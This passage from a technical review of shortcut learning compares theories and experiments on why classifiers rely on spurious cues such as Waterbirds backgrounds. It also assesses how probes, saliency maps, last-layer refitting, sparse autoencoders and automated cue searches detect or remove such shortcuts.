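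An ordinary penalty on large weights helped much less. In a version with 800 coordinates, the best result was about 50%, and stronger penalties made the classifier worse. This fits the explanation based on weight size, because the core feature requires a larger weight than the shortcut.

Pezeshki and colleagues originally proposed SD as a remedy for gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues point out that the theory behind it assumes that different examples have nearly perpendicular gradients. This assumption fails in the linear task, where two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 before noise. SD still works there.

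The success of margin control doesn't prove that margins were the only cause. A loss that aims for a fixed margin treats classification rather like regression, and here one coordinate, the core feature, equals the label exactly, so any regression method with enough examples would find it. A harder test of margin control would use a core feature that doesn't match the label exactly.

SD raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. All four margin losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the researchers gave the margin losses separate settings for each class to deal with class imbalance. Lim and colleagues' Waterbirds network seemed to favour the more common class, so some of the improvement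 could come from correcting that tendency.

On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. The best run used large values of both and stopped after 13 passes, when aligned and conflicting examples had similar losses of about 0.4. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings prevented the margins from growing, but they didn't test that separately.

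### Larger clusters under squared error

Lim and colleagues argue that the shortcut can survive without any preference for large margins. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns a linear network trained with squared error, which penalises outputs above the target as well as below it. The data again consist of round Gaussian clusters. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

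$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{S+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},\qquad S=\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $S$ is the average variance within clusters.

For example, suppose the data form four clusters with the same variance. The aligned examples are in clusters at $(1,0)$, labelled +1, and $(-1,0)$, labelled −1. The conflicting examples are in clusters at $(0,1)$, labelled +1, and $(0,-1)$, labelled −1. Each opposite pair acts like one cluster with the pair's combined share of the data, which is 95% for the aligned pair and 5% for the conflicting pair.

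| Variance $S$ | Aligned weight | Conflicting weight | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 84% | 54% |

If every cluster is a single point, a network trained with squared error fits them all exactly, whatever their sizes. Once the clusters spread out, the network can't fit every example and is less accurate on the small clusters. The last row applies the proposition beyond its assumption that the clusters barely overlap.

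The formula alone doesn't make the network misclassify a typical conflicting example. The output at the centre of each small cluster always has the correct sign, and only examples far enough from the centre are misclassified. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since even the classifier with the best average accuracy would get only about 94% of conflicting examples right at a variance of 0.1. The linear network gets 86% right, so most of its errors on these examples are avoidable.

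Lim and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters. Changing the cluster sizes left the decision boundary in place when the variances were small, but moved it in favour of the larger clusters when the variances were large. They argue that the proposition applies beyond the constant-kernel setting because it describes the best function for the data. However, it describes only the best linear function, and a network flexible enough to represent any function could do better.

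They also caution that the kernel's eigenvalues may not reveal a feature's final influence. Moving a cluster's centre further out increases the eigenvalue but can reduce the weight $w_k$. The cluster's typical contribution to the output, $w_k\|\mu_k\|$, still increases. For example, at a variance of 0.1, doubling the distance of the aligned clusters lowers their weight from 0.90 to 0.49 but raises their contribution from 0.90 to 0.97.

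Corollary 3.3 connects this result to margin control by showing that a very strong SD penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared error. The penalty keeps all outputs close to zero, where the slope of cross-entropy is about one half for every example. The loss then rewards outputs in the correct direction equally and penalises their squares, as squared error does. Adding SD to squared error doesn't move the boundary. Strong margin control can therefore leave a network relying on the shortcut exactly as much as it would under squared error.

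The corollary covers an infinitely strong penalty, but Lim and colleagues saw the effect at finite strengths too. In their four-cluster example, the boundary from cross-entropy with SD already matched the squared-error boundary at a penalty strength of 1.0. On Colored-MNIST and Waterbirds, the network's final accuracy was about the same with cross-entropy, squared error or SD.

The Waterbirds result doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement that Puli and colleagues reported, because the experiments differed. Lim and colleagues fixed the SD strength at 0.1. Puli and colleagues tuned the strength, learning rate and weight decay, and chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Even with this tuning, networks trained with SD misclassified about a fifth of the worst group. Margin control may reduce reliance on the background without eliminating it.

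### When the core feature is noisy

The two groups' theoretical results also fit together once we allow for noise in the core feature. Take the linear task of Puli and colleagues and replace the exact core coordinate $y$ with $y+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$. With unlimited training data, squared error gives the shortcut and the core feature typical contributions of

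$$\frac{0.8\,\tau^2}{0.36+\tau^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.36}{0.36+\tau^2}.$$

The noise coordinates contribute nothing, because there is no fixed set of examples to memorise.

| Variance of core noise | Shortcut | Core feature | Shortcut ÷ core | Same ratio for the optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
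| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 1.10 |

The first row is Puli and colleagues' task, where squared error gives the shortcut no weight. The squared-error classifier follows the shortcut on a typical conflicting example once the noise variance exceeds 0.45, while the optimal classifier does so only above 0.91. Squared error gives the shortcut about twice the relative weight it should have at every nonzero noise level, and about 3.2 times at 95% agreement.

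Puli and colleagues showed that a shortcut can persist even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and that controlling the margins can then remove it. Lim and colleagues found that when the data are scattered, a shortcut can persist without margin maximisation. These results don't show how much each mechanism contributes on Waterbirds, where birds are hard to recognise and the networks also memorise training images.

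In an experiment by Li and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to Colored-MNIST images increased the network's shortcut bias. This result fits both accounts, because the noise made the digits harder to recognise, as in the table above, and gave the network more random detail to memorise. Smaller training batches reduced the bias, which neither account directly predicts.

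### The theorem about linear networks

Puli and colleagues' linear classifier relied heavily on an amplified shortcut, but Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and definitions of bias.

| Result | Noise | Training data | Meaning of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues' theorem | Almost none within each class | Unlimited | Greater sensitivity to changes in one feature's amplification |
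| Puli and colleagues' theorem | None in the core feature, but many noise coordinates | Limited | Larger contribution from the shortcut than from the core feature |
| Lim and colleagues' proposition | Scatter in every direction | Unlimited | Larger weights for larger clusters |

The noise coordinates make the biggest difference. Hermann and colleagues also use synthetic inputs with 100 coordinates, but these inputs all lie in one plane, so a linear classifier can use only the two numbers that generated each input. It has no spare directions in which to memorise conflicting examples. A 2021 analysis by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues concluded that linear classifiers learn only the core feature, but Puli and colleagues point out that it also left out noise coordinates.

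The effect of amplifying a coordinate also depends on the loss. Amplification doesn't change the best linear solution under squared error, but maximising the margin penalises large weights, and an amplified coordinate needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output.

The linear classifier in Puli and colleagues' experiment would count as strongly biased by Hermann and colleagues' measure. Its accuracies of 90% and 30% imply a reliance of +0.40, while the optimal classifier has a reliance of −1 because it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the difference, +1.40. The theorem is about sensitivity to amplification, so it doesn't rule out this result.

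### A concept that no single coordinate reveals

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a core feature that a linear classifier can't use. Every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Either coordinate alone gives no information about the label. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining coordinates are random.

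In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network was trained on a fresh batch of examples at every step. The network had no fixed training set to memorise, so memorisation cannot explain any continued use of the shortcut.

The analysis divides training into phases. In the very short Phase Ia, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially in Phase Ib. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut gets an extra push at each step that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates (about 100 for 10,000 coordinates). By the end of this phase, the network classifies almost every input by the shortcut.

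In Phase II, the aligned examples have large positive margins and the conflicting examples have large negative margins. The loss on the aligned examples flattens, which slows the growth of the shortcut weights and suppresses the XOR weights much more. This resembles gradient starvation, but the proof covers a nonlinear network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and doesn't assume that the network's kernel stays constant.

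Theorem 3.2 describes the network after about as many training steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on aligned examples and to 0 on conflicting ones. The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples, $\lambda$, to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, and it doesn't cover much longer training.

With a constant share of conflicting examples, the outcome may be different. The shortcut weights stop growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut equals the shortcut's accuracy, such as 95% when $\lambda$ is 5%. The conflicting examples still have steep losses at that point, so they can keep teaching the network XOR. For one idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

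$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The next table uses their formula for when the XOR weight catches up with the shortcut weight. It assumes the XOR weight starts at 0.001 and measures time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Conflicting share | Growth rate | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
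| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

At 0.1%, the network needs about 21 times as long as at 5%. A network that seems to have settled on a very reliable shortcut may therefore just need more training. The calculation starts after the shortcut weight has stopped growing and ignores how the growing XOR weight changes the margins, so it only roughly predicts how a whole network would behave.

Simulations of full networks broadly support this explanation. With 100 input coordinates, ten neurons and a large enough share of conflicting examples, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The shortcut weights shrank but didn't disappear, and some neurons ended up using mainly XOR while others used mainly the shortcut. In simulations with 50 neurons, networks trained with larger shares of conflicting examples eventually classified both aligned and conflicting examples perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar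 call this evidence preliminary and haven't proved the explanation for a full network. The simulations show that a network can learn the ground-truth label and still keep neurons that respond mainly to the shortcut, which its predicted classes alone would not reveal.

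## What the network's internals can show

A network can contain shortcut neurons even when its answers are correct, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, and it can hold more information about the core feature than its wrong answers suggest. Evidence from inside a network can therefore bear on three separate questions.

- Does the network represent the core feature? It does if someone could recover the kind of bird from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a picture.
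- Does the network use the core feature? It does if changing that information inside the network changes the output.
- Does the output follow the core feature's label?

The earlier example with invented numbers included a network that represents the bird and uses it, but always answers by the background.

### Linear probes

A linear probe, like the one Mehri and Schütze used, is a linear classifier fitted to a frozen network's activations. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for a picture $x$, the probe classifies the picture as "waterbird" when $w\cdot h(x)+b>0$, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. High accuracy on new pictures means a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the kind of bird. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes this from the weaker claim that the information is present in some form, which might require a more complex decoder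 to extract.

A probe trained to identify the kind of bird on the standard Waterbirds training set could be 95% accurate by detecting the background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can detect something that merely goes with its target. Evenly mixing the backgrounds in the probe's training pictures prevents it from relying on them. A probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this in language models, researchers use control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe learns these labels easily, its success on the real task is only weak evidence about what the network represents.

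Even a well-designed probe shows only that the network represents a feature, because later layers may ignore it. One way to test use is to delete the probe's direction from the activations,

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and run the rest of the network on $h'$. Elazar and colleagues did a version of this with language models in 2021. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe could read a property need not correlate with how much the property mattered to the model's performance.

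*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision transformers that count objects, a probe could read the count from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, even though swapping in other activations there did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

### Last-layer retraining

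The final layer of most image classifiers is a linear classifier, so a linear probe trained on the previous layer's output can replace it. Kirichenko and colleagues made this replacement in 2022 to test what networks had learned about birds and hair colour.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new final layer on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from every group.
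4. Compare the accuracy in each group before and after.

The table gives their worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50.

| Training before the final layer was refitted | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset without its smallest groups | 31.9% | 89.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
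| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | n/a | 88.7% | n/a | 73.1% |

In the second row, the new layer was trained on a small balanced set of training pictures instead of held-out ones. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%, so the set couldn't have taught the network to recognise birds by itself.

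But most of what the new layer used on Waterbirds came from ImageNet. A network that had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%, while one without ImageNet training reached 53.9%. So the first row is weak evidence that networks learn about birds from Waterbirds while relying on the background. CelebA gives better evidence, because training on its portraits raised the result from 73.1% to 88.3%.

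A further experiment shows why a probe needs a baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two small images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder image below as the core feature. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then refitted its final layer to classify the bottom images. The refitted network distinguished 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, though its original training had not required this. When the shortcut matched the label perfectly, networks trained on the stacked images reached 99% on the 7s and 9s, which was better than this baseline. For clothing and for cars and trucks, they did about as well as the baseline.

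*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) used the same procedure to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. Refitting the final layers changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. So Group DRO had mostly changed how the final layer weighted the features, not how well the network represented birds. With a larger pretrained network, refitting reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

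Final layers were also fitted to name the background. In a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation, their worst-group accuracy was about 91%, almost the same as for the bird. Knowing how accurately each feature could be decoded would not have been enough to predict which one the network's answers favoured.

Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task by training a network to name the background, with the bird as the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary test pictures and 93.1% after they removed the birds.

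Refitting lowered average accuracy, with groups weighted by their training shares, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is reasonable, because the background helps on pictures like the training ones. The new layer is also fitted on equal numbers of each class, which corrects any preference for the more common class. This correction is probably a small part of the improvement. In the earlier log-odds calculation for Lim and colleagues' network, removing the constant that favours "landbird" raises worst-group accuracy only from 47% to 55%.

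### Neurons that respond to both features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied a ResNet-18 very similar to the network behind the "both" rule, with ImageNet weights and the same learning rate and weight decay. They also varied how often the background conflicted with the bird, with a fixed training set size, and tested the same birds on both backgrounds. The last column shows the result of applying the majority procedure to their accuracies.

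| Conflicting share of each class | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Learned label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% | Bird |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% | Bird |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% | "Both" |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% | Background |

The figures in the 5% row are within three points of those for Lim and colleagues' network in every group, so the "both" rule is repeatable for this kind of network. As the correlation becomes stronger, the rule appears between two simpler outcomes. The first row shows that some birds are hard to recognise even when the background carries no information. The network still got 16% of waterbirds on land wrong, compared with 54% at the usual correlation. It made far fewer errors on landbirds, which fits a bias towards the more common class, although mislabelled species may also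 contribute.

Refitting the final layer of the standard network raised its worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82%, but the neurons the new layer used were, on average, almost as responsive to backgrounds, rather than birds, as those used before. Le and colleagues measured this by making a heatmap for each neuron, showing which parts of a picture affected it most, and calculating how much of the highlighted area lay on the background. They call the average over 50 pictures the neuron's spurious score. Refitting set 52% of the final-layer weights to zero, but the average score only fell from 0.45 to 0.42. In a vision transformer, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 86% and left the average score at 0.14.

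A small example shows how this is possible. Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $w$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose two neurons compute

$$h_1=b+w \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2=b-w.$$

A final layer that computes $h_1-0.5h_2$ gives $0.5b+1.5w$, which depends mostly on the background, while one that computes $h_1+h_2$ gives $2b$, which doesn't depend on it at all. Both layers use the same two neurons, and each neuron responds to both features.

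Le and colleagues conclude that refitting doesn't truly eliminate the learned shortcut. The network does still represent the shortcut, but its output can stop depending on the background. The spurious score can't show whether this has happened, because it ignores the sign and size of each neuron's weight. It also measures where in the picture a neuron responds rather than what it responds to. Backgrounds cover more of these pictures than birds do, so even a randomly placed heatmap would score above 0.5.

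### Saliency maps and planted shortcuts

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Grad-CAM, a common variant, uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Papers often present such maps as evidence of what a network uses. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps on Waterbirds and concludes that networks with ordinary training rely on the background, while its method suppresses it.

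Researchers can test the maps themselves by planting a shortcut, because they then know what the maps should highlight. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a Google study that inserted two made-up words into film reviews. When both words were present, their order determined the label, but one word alone had no effect. A BERT classifier trained on these reviews scored 100% on a test set with both words in every review. One trained on the original reviews scored at chance, so the first must have learned the shortcut.

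The researchers then checked how often each method ranked the two words highest. Precision was 1.00 for the length of the gradient, 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients, and 0.31 for the gradient multiplied by the input. LIME masks words and records the effect, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input. Single-word shortcuts were easy to find, but a method that worked well on one model could fail on another. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't reveal the rule, because it wouldn't show that the order of the two words matters.

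In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of them to the associated class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%. They compared each model's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. The table gives the similarity for the tag in dog photographs, with 1 meaning that the maps are identical.

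| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost equally whether or not the model relied on it. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal model. All the methods performed poorly on blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

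Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4 when people saw no explanation. It fell to 3 when they saw an explanation but hadn't been told about possible shortcuts, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people were warned about shortcuts and shown results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept affects a class. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and gives a more favorable assessment of some of them.

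Comparing models can reduce false alarms. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare the audited model's map with maps from two others, one trained on roughly balanced data and one trained to predict the shortcut. They count a region as evidence of the shortcut if the audited model's map and the shortcut model's map agree there in ways that the balanced model's map doesn't explain. A region can also count when both models give it unusually little importance, so a highlighted region isn't always one the audited model treats as important. On Waterbirds, CelebA and three medical datasets, they found several recurring patterns that a single average map would hide.

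### A bird and a background that both light up

None of this is enough to identify the "both" rule. Let $b$ and $w$ now be the strengths of the evidence for a waterbird and for water, each between 0 and 1. The table shows four possible scores and their gradients with respect to $(b,w)$. A positive score means "waterbird".

| Score | Learned label | Gradient, waterbird on water | Gradient, waterbird on land |
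|---|---|---|---|
| $b+w-1.5$ | "Both" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $b+w-0.5$ | "Either" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $bw-0.5$ | "Both" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $2b+w-1.5$ | Bird | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

For a waterbird on water, the first three networks have the same gradient. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so a map can't distinguish "both" from "either" when the network adds up its evidence. The last network always bases its answer on the bird, but its map still highlights the background. Lim and colleagues' maps for individual eigenfunctions of the kernel have the same limitation.

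The scores themselves are more informative. Take a waterbird and a landbird, show each on water and on land, and compute

$$S_{\text{waterbird, water}}-S_{\text{waterbird, land}}-S_{\text{landbird, water}}+S_{\text{landbird, land}}.$$

The result is zero if the network adds separate contributions and positive if it has a detector for the combination, as in the third row. Kirichenko and colleagues found that scores on Waterbirds are roughly additive, which suggests a value near zero for their ResNet-50. For Lim and colleagues' network, the earlier log-odds give −1.3. A detector for waterbirds on water should make this value positive, so the result fits better with a sum that includes a constant shifting the score towards "landbird". Scores for individual pictures would be a better test than group averages.

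### Silencing the shortcut

Intervening on a network can show whether it uses a feature, but neurons that respond to both bird and background are poor targets. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It converts the activations $x$ into a longer list of units $h$, reconstructs them as $\hat{x}$, and learns by minimising

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|h_j|.$$

The second term keeps most units at or near zero for any given picture, which encourages each unit to respond to something specific.

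Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer. They measured how strongly each unit correlated with the shortcut in a few labelled pictures, set the top 1% of units to zero, and passed the reconstruction to the original final layer. Each group needs an equal number of pictures, because otherwise a unit that responds to waterbirds would also correlate with water. The table gives the Waterbirds results with 25 labelled pictures per group.

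| Network | Version | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 67.9% | 82.7% |
| | Units silenced | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| | Final layer refitted | 78.4% | 88.1% |
| AlexNet | Original | 20.2% | 66.8% |
| | Units silenced | 41.2% | 70.5% |
| | Final layer refitted | 58.4% | 68.7% |

Each group has 100 test pictures, so the average accuracy of the other three groups can be calculated from these figures. Silencing raised that average from 87.6% to 93.3% for the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 82.3% to 80.3% for AlexNet, an older and smaller network. Refitting AlexNet's final layer helped the worst group more than silencing did, but lowered the average of the other three to 72.1%.

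The paper doesn't report results for each group separately, so it doesn't show which answers changed. This matters because silencing units that respond to water should mainly help landbirds on water. Those units already have low activity when the background is land, so waterbirds on land would need them activated instead. Accuracy stayed about the same until the researchers had silenced more than 70% of the units. They interpret this as a stable separation of shortcut and core features, but many units may just have little effect. Silencing the same number of random units would help distinguish these explanations.

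Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set individual units in a late layer of CLIP to a high value and measured how the output changed. Of 12,000 units, 1,322 had a strong and specific effect. A unit that tracks the background may therefore have little effect on the answer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, silencing selected units worked best in the middle layers, whereas Ahsan and colleagues intervened at the end of the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did poorly at isolating related facts and didn't consistently outperform ordinary probes.

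Removing a shortcut can also appear to damage the core feature. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They then learned which of its connections to switch off, using training data that excluded the benign images with patches.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
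|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 93% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 93% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 49% |
| Malignant, patch added | 37% | 45% |

These figures come from the paper's chart; its text gives 99% for both benign groups afterwards. Le and colleagues attribute the fall from 57% to 49% to connections that carried information about malignancy as well as patches. A simpler explanation is that malignant lesions never had patches in training, so the absence of a patch was evidence of malignancy, and a network that ignores patches can't use that evidence. Average accuracy on the two malignant groups was 47% both before and after the intervention. The intervention made the network less sensitive to patches, but there is little sign that it made malignant lesions harder to recognise.

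Correcting a shortcut too strongly can create a new worst group. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) counteracts a shortcut by changing a single weight. Worst-group accuracy peaked at a correction strength of 13 on Waterbirds and 65 on CelebA, then declined as a different group became the worst. Accuracy on the original worst group alone would not show this decline.

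### When the answers and the internals disagree

If a network's answers follow the background, it has learned the background label, even if a probe can identify the birds from its internals. The probe's result helps predict what is needed to fix the network. On Waterbirds, refitting the final layer was enough for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but the network without ImageNet training needed better features first.

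In the opposite case, the network classifies by the bird, but a probe can still identify the background. A network can represent many things that don't affect its output, so this isn't an error in itself. But the network could learn to use the background if someone later trains it on biased data. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a single pass through such data was enough to make networks choose the texture on most conflicting images.

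An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If the answers clearly depend on the background but silencing the units that track it has no effect, other units may carry the same information. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't find a complete set of shortcut neurons. A lack of effect therefore shouldn't outweigh a clear difference between groups. If silencing does change the answers, the four-group table is still the best way to see what the network now does.

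Most of these methods also depend on someone already knowing the shortcut. Ahsan and colleagues needed as few as 50 labelled pictures, all from one class of bird, but they still had to know to label the background.

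## Testing when the shortcut is not annotated

For most datasets, nobody has recorded which examples contain a shortcut feature. Researchers can propose possible shortcuts and test each one, but this finds only the shortcuts that a person or program proposes. They can also use the network's behaviour to guess in which examples the shortcut and the true concept predict different labels. This can find a shortcut nobody suspected, but it depends on assumptions about how networks behave on such examples, and it usually doesn't identify what the examples have in common.

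### Proposing cues and testing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled "entailment" if the first sentence implies the second, "contradiction" if the first rules out the second, and "neutral" otherwise.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
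2. The pipeline removes duplicates and faulty code, then keeps the ten best patterns whose association with a label holds in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI it started with 625 candidates.
3. For each cue, it takes examples that have the cue but whose true label is not the one the cue suggests. It checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often here than on examples without the cue.
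4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the right answer the same. The cue counts as confirmed if the probability of its label falls by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

Here is step 3 with invented counts. The cue is a negation word, which suggests "contradiction", but none of these examples is a contradiction.

| Second sentence | Examples | Predicted "contradiction" | Rate |
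|---|---|---|---|
| Has a negation word | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Has none | 2,000 | 140 | 7% |

If negation made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate would be 200/2,400, or 8.3%. The two-proportion test divides the observed difference by the standard error it would then have:

$$z=\frac{0.15-0.07}{\sqrt{0.083\times0.917\times\left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{2000}\right)}}\approx 5.3.$$

The pipeline's threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a $z$ of 2.33, so negation passes easily. With the same rates and a tenth as many examples, $z$ would be 1.7 and negation would fail. The comparison group also excludes real contradictions, because correct predictions of "contradiction" would raise that group's rate and could hide the effect.

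The test can't show that negation caused the extra errors, because sentences with negation may also be harder to understand. The test also needs a classifier that still makes mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava run it on training data, where a network that had memorised every label would appear free of shortcuts, so held-out data would be safer.

All ten MNLI cues passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, and the edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three measures of word overlap had the largest effects, and their removal lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points.

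One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test for both models. Of the ten cues, it had the strongest association with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that models don't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The evidence for this is thin because the test had only 27 examples, compared with 421 for ordinary negation words. Removing the cue lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did (7.9 points). With the same average effect and spread in BERT, about 70 examples would have been enough to confirm the effect. The difference between the two models is better supported, since the three cues that only BERT used had average effects below 3 points in RoBERTa.

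If an example contains several cues, the pipeline removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each cue. Edits can also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 preserved it.

On film reviews, the pipeline tested 13 cues made of words like "excellent" and "terrible" and confirmed none. This is a useful control because it shows that the edits don't confirm every cue. The result doesn't rule out that BERT uses these words, because each edited review still had to express the same sentiment in some other way.

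On CivilComments, the edits confirmed that the classifier used all ten cues. Several were mentions of religious or racial groups, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. Another was the presence of insults such as "idiot", and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. An insult is a fairly good reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the cues found by the pipeline are shortcuts. The pipeline also misses any cue that a line of code can't detect, such as topic or writing style.

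### Guessing the groups from errors

An older approach, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) states the assumption behind such methods, which is that low-loss examples resemble the majority group and high-loss examples resemble the minority.

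On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The published figures also imply what else was in the error set.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% |

More than half of the errors were on waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds. Removing these examples from the error set lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method improved the network partly by correcting its bias toward the more common class. Someone looking through the error set for a shortcut might have noticed the waterbirds before the backgrounds.

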